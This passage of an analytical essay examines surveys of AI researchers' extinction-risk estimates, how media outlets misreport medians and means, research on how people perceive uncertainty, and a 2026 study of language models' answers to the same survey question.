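Grace and colleagues don't publish separate means for people who had thought a lot and people who had thought little. A table in their appendix compares the two groups' upper tails, but its figure of 71 percent conflicts with the survey's totals, and its row for extremely good outcomes conflicts with the next table. That row gives the share of answers above 10 percent as 41 percent among people who had thought a lot and 68 percent among those who had thought little. The next table lists their medians as 15 and 10 percent respectively, so at least half of the first group and at most half of the second should be above 10 percent. Swapping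 the columns would fix this row but not the one with the 71 percent figure. Until somebody recalculates the table from the public data, it can't support a claim about who gives the high answers.

The published totals are enough to estimate the most that committed safety researchers could have added to the mean. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which AI Impacts explained as "a particular interest of mine". That group probably includes nearly all of the committed safety researchers. In the worst case, its members gave the highest answers to question 1. About half of them could then have answered up to 100 percent and the rest up to 70, which would account for at most 8.7 points of the 16.2 percent mean. The mean among everyone else would still be at least 8 percent.

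### Groups that select themselves

A survey of people who really are committed suggests that the worst case is much too pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. If the 10.3 percent of AI researchers with a particular interest had answered question 1 like this group, the mean among the other researchers would have been about 14 percent.

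The audience at Harvard, surveyed in March 2026, was even more worried. They had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Group | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, question 1 (2023) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders (2026) | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk (2026) | 89 | 40 to 60% | 50.5% |

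The questions weren't identical. The safety leaders estimated the risk from all causes, and the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". Both surveys also took place more than two years after the survey of researchers, and AI advanced a great deal in between. Still, the choice of group changes the median by a factor of five or ten, while the choice between median and mean changes the researchers' figure by a factor of three. The most important fact to report with the number is therefore which group answered, and a headline that says only "experts" omits it.

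People go into AI safety because they think the risk is high, so their high answers partly reflect who chooses to join the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the paper on the Harvard survey, suggests that AI researchers' choice of career could instead bias them towards low estimates, since people who expect a technology to end in disaster are presumably less keen to build it.

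The Harvard results also show that some people readily change their estimates. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent after a 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation and audience questions. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved to a higher range and none to a lower one, and the group's mean rose by 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Some people may have changed their answers out of politeness to the speaker.

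The paper also recorded how confident people were in their estimates, which the AI Impacts survey doesn't do for extinction. Before the talk, only 17 percent of the audience felt very or completely confident. The 40 to 60 percent answer was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which probably made it tempting for people who had no idea.

High answers can also be second-hand. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from October 2005, when many people feared an avian flu pandemic. Public health experts and technology experts estimated the chance that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the health experts said about 10 percent, and the technology experts gave higher figures. According to the article, this was because the technology experts had seen how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the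 probability must be high. But 10 percent was enough to justify the concern, because the experts expected the disease to kill 15 percent of those infected. An AI researcher who has read Geoffrey Hinton's warnings could likewise infer a high probability from his concern.

In the flu survey, though, the people who knew most about the subject gave lower answers, while in the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher ones.

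### Familiarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether people who know the AI safety literature worry more. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 replies (10 percent). Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of the term or knew only the name.

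Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30). Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Knowing about the "AI alignment problem" in general was not significantly related to any of the main beliefs. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, many of whom Field had recruited from a fellowship programme. The safety researchers rated the claim that the risks are overstated at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics rated it at 3.27. A small group that knows all the terms and is very worried could by itself produce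 much of a correlation this size.

Field also ran an experiment that bears more directly on whether sceptics simply hadn't come across the arguments. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Opinions barely changed, though reading an argument should have had some effect if it was new to the sceptics. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got as far as the questions after it, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

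Field's most useful result for interpreting extreme answers is probably that related opinions tend to go together. People who thought that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could turn it off and that others exaggerate the danger. People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to reject all three views. Typing errors wouldn't correlate with other beliefs like this. Field reports agreement with statements, not probabilities of extinction, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many high and low answers reflect a considered view of what AI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned participants still gave a median of 20 percent after eight weeks of debate with sceptics, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

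### Forecasting records

A considered view can still be wrong, and the best available test of accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants also made short-range forecasts in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

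Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent. Three other questions were about test scores of language models. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
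| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

In each row, the experts' probability is between two and four times as high as the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because they all came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. They are closer to a single surprise, after which someone who had trusted both groups equally should favor the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 on the speed of AI progress. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied, and the odds would be about 65 to 1.

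Over all the questions, experts and superforecasters had nearly identical scores. On climate technology, experts in that field expected more progress than superforecasters did and were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which helped their forecasts on AI and hurt them on climate technology.

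The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. This is a reason to publish a summary of many answers instead of quoting one famous expert. It isn't a reason to prefer the median to the mean, because the Forecasting Research Institute gives this result only for medians. The combined forecasts also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and such a rule doesn't help with an event that has never happened.

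The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose estimates to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of the long-term risks, so these data give no reason to put extra weight on either the high answers or the low ones.

The Olympiad result is also evidence about how fast AI is progressing, not how dangerous it is. More results will arrive in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent, but this question is also about what AI can do rather than its danger.

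Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right. The median extinction risk by 2100 was 0.38 percent among the superforecasters and 3 percent among the AI experts, which implies survival chances of 99.62 and 97 percent. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of 99.62 / 97, or 1.03. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then give the superforecasters a 50.7 percent chance of having been right.

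## What reporters and readers take from each summary

Most people learn the results of the AI Impacts survey from a headline, a textbook or a campaign page rather than the paper itself, and these accounts differ widely even when they describe the same survey round.

Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, is the simplest version of the 2023 results, and it presents a median as if the researchers had agreed on it. The article opens with a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity. But only question 2 was about losing control of AI, and its median was 10 percent, so Gizmodo halved the result by combining one question's wording with another's number. A picture caption adds that "some researchers" put this risk at 10 percent or more, when 51 percent of them did.

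Scientific American wrote that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more, and mentioned that the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. This summary is accurate and suggests that the answers differed. But readers can't tell from it how far above 5 percent the answers went, or that about half of the respondents to question 1 gave 5 percent or less.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reports that AI researchers estimate a mean extinction risk of 14.4 percent within 100 years. This is the result for question 3, which had a median of 5 percent. The chapter cites Wikipedia as one of its sources, and an August 2025 copy of the Wikipedia article, hosted on the Sizzltek wiki, gives both figures, so Grey and Segerie seem to have kept the mean and dropped the median.

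They do add that individual estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, and they list 12 well-known people as examples, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent to the investor Marc Andreessen at 0. The list gives the right range but makes very high estimates look much more common than they are. Three of the 12 are above 80 percent, whereas only about one in twenty respondents to question 1 answered 70 percent or more.

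Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report a threshold share in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and they state the condition that AI able to outperform humans at every task will exist. This is the most complete of the four versions. It uses the lowest of the survey's four shares, although 51 percent would have better supported the paper's argument for halting the development of superintelligence.

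However, the same paper's introduction claims that many experts think there is "around a 10% chance" of extinction, and a later section calls a 10 percent chance unacceptable. Here the threshold has turned into an estimate. The 38 percent who answered at least 10 include people who answered 20 or 50, and the other 62 percent answered less than 10. (The introduction also cites two other collections of expert opinion, so the claim may not rest on this survey alone.)

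The last column of the table is a guess at what a reader with no other information would conclude.

| Version | Used by | Likely impression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 5% chance | Gizmodo | Researchers agree on a small but real risk |
| Half said 5% or more | Scientific American | Researchers differ, and many see some risk |
| A mean of 14.4% | Grey and Segerie | Researchers put the risk at about one in seven |
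| 38% said at least 10% | Scher and colleagues | A large minority sees a serious risk |

Some of the contrast comes from the papers using different questions. Grey and Segerie would have reported 9 percent if they had taken the mean from the outcome question, and Scher and colleagues would have reported 41 percent if they had taken their share from question 3.

### Common errors

Those four figures all appear in the survey's results or follow from them. Other reports changed the meaning of a figure.

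One error is to call the median a mean. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton 2024), an IFLScience article, gives 5 percent as the "mean prediction" for both question 1 and question 3. The means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent. Readers can spot the mistake because the article also gives the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more. On question 1, that share was 47 percent, which contributes at least 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 points to the mean. A mean of 5 would leave at most 0.3 points for everyone else, and would require nearly all of the 47 percent to have answered exactly 10.

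IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) calls the 5 percent median an "average estimate". Statisticians sometimes count the median as an average, but most readers will assume the figure is a mean.

Several outlets dropped the words "at least". On the outcome question, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad result a probability of 5 percent or more. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* described them as a majority who "thought there was a 5% chance", though nearly two thirds of them had answered 10 percent or more. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) has "at least" in its headline but drops it in the text. Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) keeps "5% or greater" in both headline and text.

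The text accompanying The Independent's short video *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* combines that error with another. It reports that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. The 48 percent is the share of optimists who answered 5 percent or more, and the optimists were the 68 percent of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among all respondents the share was 58 percent. Gizmodo applied the 48 percent to the right group but wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" possibility. The figure counts only those who answered at least 5 percent, so any optimists who answered 1 or 2 percent would make the non-zero share larger.

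Writers can also misreport a probability as a share of people. In an otherwise careful paper on expert disagreement, Field writes that the median expert answered 2061 when asked when AI will exceed human performance, and that "10% answered 2026". But respondents didn't each name one year. Both dates come from the average of their probability curves, as Grace and colleagues calculate it. The average curve from the 2016 survey reached 50 percent in 2061 and presumably reached about 10 percent in 2026, so Field's 10% is a probability, not a share of experts.

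In 2023, Katja Grace warned against misreading the "median 5%" for extinction in this way. Semafor made a related mistake when it wrote that nearly 58 percent "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Respondents were not asked whether they agreed with any statement, and someone who answered 1 percent might well have agreed with that one too.

Reporters can present a majority view as unanimous. According to Time's short profile *Katja Grace*, researchers' opinions vary widely but "they all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research. In the survey, 70 percent wanted society to give this research more priority than it has now, and 30 percent did not.

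Mistakes involving the number 5 may be common because it appears in the paper in several roles. Five percent is the median answer to three of the four questions, and it is also the threshold that 58 percent of all respondents and 48 percent of the optimists reached. A reporter in a hurry could easily attach one group's percentage to another claim. AI Impacts' announcement, which DailyAI reproduced, reads "Median 5% or more" because the median was 5 percent on some questions and 10 percent on another. A reader who doesn't know that will take "or more" to describe the individual answers.

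### Correct figures that mislead

In Vox's newsletter Future Perfect, Piper (2024) pointed out that the 2022 median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome hid a split between the 48 percent of respondents who answered 10 percent or more and the 25 percent who answered 0. Only about a quarter were anywhere near the median, with answers above 0 and below 10 percent. Somebody who reads "5 percent" probably imagines that most researchers gave a figure close to that. Piper concluded that even the most respected researchers disagree with one another and are "radically uncertain" about the future, which no single percentage can convey.

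An accurate figure can also be out of date. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the 48 percent from 2022, though the share had fallen to 38 percent a year later. The page also attributes the figure to a survey of 738 conference attendees, when it came from 559 published authors. Scher and colleagues cite the newer figure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president co-wrote the book. Readers can therefore get figures ten points apart from two closely connected sources.

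PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks people by their estimate of the chance that AI ends very badly, and includes other dangers for comparison, such as Russian roulette and shark attacks. Machine-learning researchers appear as one entry, between Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. PauseAI ranks the researchers by their mean and gives medians of 5 to 10 percent in brackets. If it used a median of 5 percent instead, they would drop below Buterin, whom Grey and Segerie list at 10 percent. The single entry also hides the disagreement among more than a thousand researchers.

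### What a range does to trust

Readers who get an accurate number still have to decide what it means. IT Brew opens its article with relief that the figure is "only" 5 percent, then asks whether that is good or bad. Axios argues that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If so, researchers and readers may understand the same figure quite differently.

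No published experiment appears to show people different summaries of an AI-risk survey and measure what they conclude. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested the effect of a talk rather than of different summaries of researchers' answers. The evidence about readers therefore comes from other subjects, such as unemployment, migration and chemicals in drinking water, and applying it to AI is partly guesswork.

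In the largest of these studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a number less. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

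Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the results of all four online experiments. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large:

| Effect, compared with the number alone | Range in figures | Statement in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

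An effect of −0.15 is hard to notice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw only the number would trust it more than a random person who also saw the range about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the range made no difference. With the statement in words instead of the range, the figure would be about 65 percent.

Readers of a real article on the BBC site saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, either alone or with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain (an effect of 0.19), but didn't trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist any less.

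This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish the spread of researchers' answers. In the third experiment, people's trust in the number fell significantly when they saw a range alone, but not when they saw it with a central estimate. So "5 percent, with most answers between 0 and 70" is probably a safer wording than "between 0 and 70 percent".

Findings about unemployment figures may not apply to extinction forecasts, though. The BBC's range extended a twentieth of the figure in either direction, while the researchers' range goes up to 14 times the median. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made little difference to people's reactions, but the gap between these two ranges is much larger. Their ranges also described how precisely statisticians had measured something that already existed. *The effects of communicating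 uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study closer to the AI case, in which people read an estimate of future deaths from COVID-19. Those who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw one number. Including a range may therefore reduce trust somewhat in a forecast of a frightening event.

Van der Bles and colleagues also used migration figures to test whether people's reactions to uncertainty depend on their politics. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less than people with positive attitudes, but adding a range changed both groups' trust by about the same amount.

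### How people read a range

Readers who trust a range may still misunderstand it. In an early experiment, Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic told members of the American public that the cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water was most likely one in a million, but possibly as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that about half of the participants thought the highest number was the correct one.

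The range in that message has a similar shape to the researchers' answers to question 1. It starts at zero, its best estimate is near the bottom, and its upper end is ten times the best estimate. If people read the AI range the same way, about half of them would believe the risk is 70 percent. The result probably wouldn't carry over exactly, because the participants were a convenience sample and a 70 percent chance of extinction is harder to believe than a ten-in-a-million chance of cancer. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* cites other studies in which a range raised the perceived risk or people relied on its upper end, and one with mixed results.

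The psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied how likely people think the different values within a range are. They showed participants ranges for various quantities and let them choose among three distribution shapes. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that about as many participants thought every value in the range was equally likely as thought the middle values were the most likely. People who were good with numbers tended to favour the middle values, and a small group thought the extremes were the most likely.

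None of the three shapes fits the AI survey, and with the two popular ones, the typical researcher's answer would be about 35 percent instead of 5 percent.

Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made participants less likely to choose the even shape or the one with heavy extremes. This is an improvement for most quantities, but it moves people towards a bell curve, and the AI answers don't form one. Dieckmann's team also found that people's worldviews affected the shape they saw, and that a graph of the true distribution weakened this effect and in one case apparently removed it. A small histogram could therefore help readers more than a carefully worded range.

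### Why experts disagree

Readers who see the full spread of answers also learn that the experts disagree, and have to explain the disagreement for themselves. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, surveyed Americans online about 56 forecasts on which experts might differ, covering climate change, crime, economics, the environment, health, politics and terrorism.

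Dieckmann and colleagues found that people with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to attribute experts' disputes to incompetence. People with more education and higher cognitive ability were the most likely to attribute them to the topic being too complex or too random to predict. The researchers compared existing groups of people, so their results don't show that education causes the difference. They also didn't test whether news of a dispute lowers trust.

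If the pattern holds for AI, some readers who see "researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent" will think the future is hard to predict, and others will think AI researchers don't know what they are doing. Both explanations are partly right. A reporter could help by adding a sentence on why the researchers disagree, for instance that some expect AI to remain a tool and others expect it to develop goals of its own.

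News stories more often explain a dispute by quoting someone from each side. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, found that this can distort readers' sense of how many experts hold each view. In his experiments, people saw how many experts were on each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. *We're easily confused about what experts really think* reports that people who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which experts largely agree and issues that divide them. Even those who knew that 80 percent of the experts were on one side overestimated the disagreement.

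*Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* offers several explanations. People may picture the dispute as one person against another and forget how many experts are on each side. They may find it hard to discount a plausible argument, even if they know few experts accept it. Or the conflict itself may make people feel generally uncertain.

Semafor's report follows this format, giving the 58 percent figure and then citing a philosopher who doubts that AI can do such damage, an editorial that calls talk of extinction unhelpful, and two campaigners who want to slow AI down. Koehler's effect probably misleads readers little about a claim such as "47 percent say at least 10 percent", because researchers really are divided there. It matters more where the survey found a clear majority. In 2022, 91 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 50 percent,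 and one quotation from each side could make them look evenly divided.

### What language models answer

Readers can also ask a chatbot. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put question 1, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers, without web access.

| | AI researchers (2023) | Language models (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
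| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0 to 70% | 3.5 to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Kauk suggests that these are not 241 independent judgments. The models' training data probably included surveys and other estimates of AI risk, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. In Kauk's view, the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

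Averaging could produce such close agreement. If somebody repeatedly picked 25 of the 1,321 researchers at random and noted their mean answer, those means would have a standard deviation of 23 / √25 = 4.6 points, the same as the models'. Averages can lie close together even when the people being averaged disagree strongly, so their closeness doesn't measure how much those people agree.

But those averages would centre on 16.2 percent, while the models' answers centre on 10, so the models can't be reproducing the survey's mean alone. Ten percent was the median for question 2, is the threshold in the most famous claim about the survey, and is within or near the ranges that several well-known researchers have given. It is also a round number. Kauk's data can't distinguish between these possible explanations.

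Other results fit less well with the idea that the models are only repeating others' estimates. A typical model's estimate rises from 7.0 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest, and expensive models are usually more capable. More reasoning hardly changed a model's estimate but raised the upper end of the interval around it. Most explanations didn't mention polls or experts, though Kauk notes that the models may have done so in reasoning that the study did not analyse.

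The models' answers vary slightly more than the table suggests, because Kauk averaged each model's five answers. The study's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for single answers, which is still about a quarter of the figure for the researchers.

This agreement could easily mislead people. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets 8, 10 and 12 percent may think the answers confirm one another, when all three chatbots may have learned from the same articles. The answers wouldn't show how widely researchers disagree, which is why Kauk warns of a consensus that does not exist among humans. The problem may be growing, since the standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones.

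Nobody seems to have tested whether users draw that conclusion. Kauk used a single English prompt that asked for the model's own estimate. A user might instead ask what experts think, and a chatbot with web access might then quote the survey. To test whether models are repeating the published estimates, Kauk proposes training models without them and seeing whether the answers change. If such models still answered about 10 percent, the polls could not be the main reason for the agreement.
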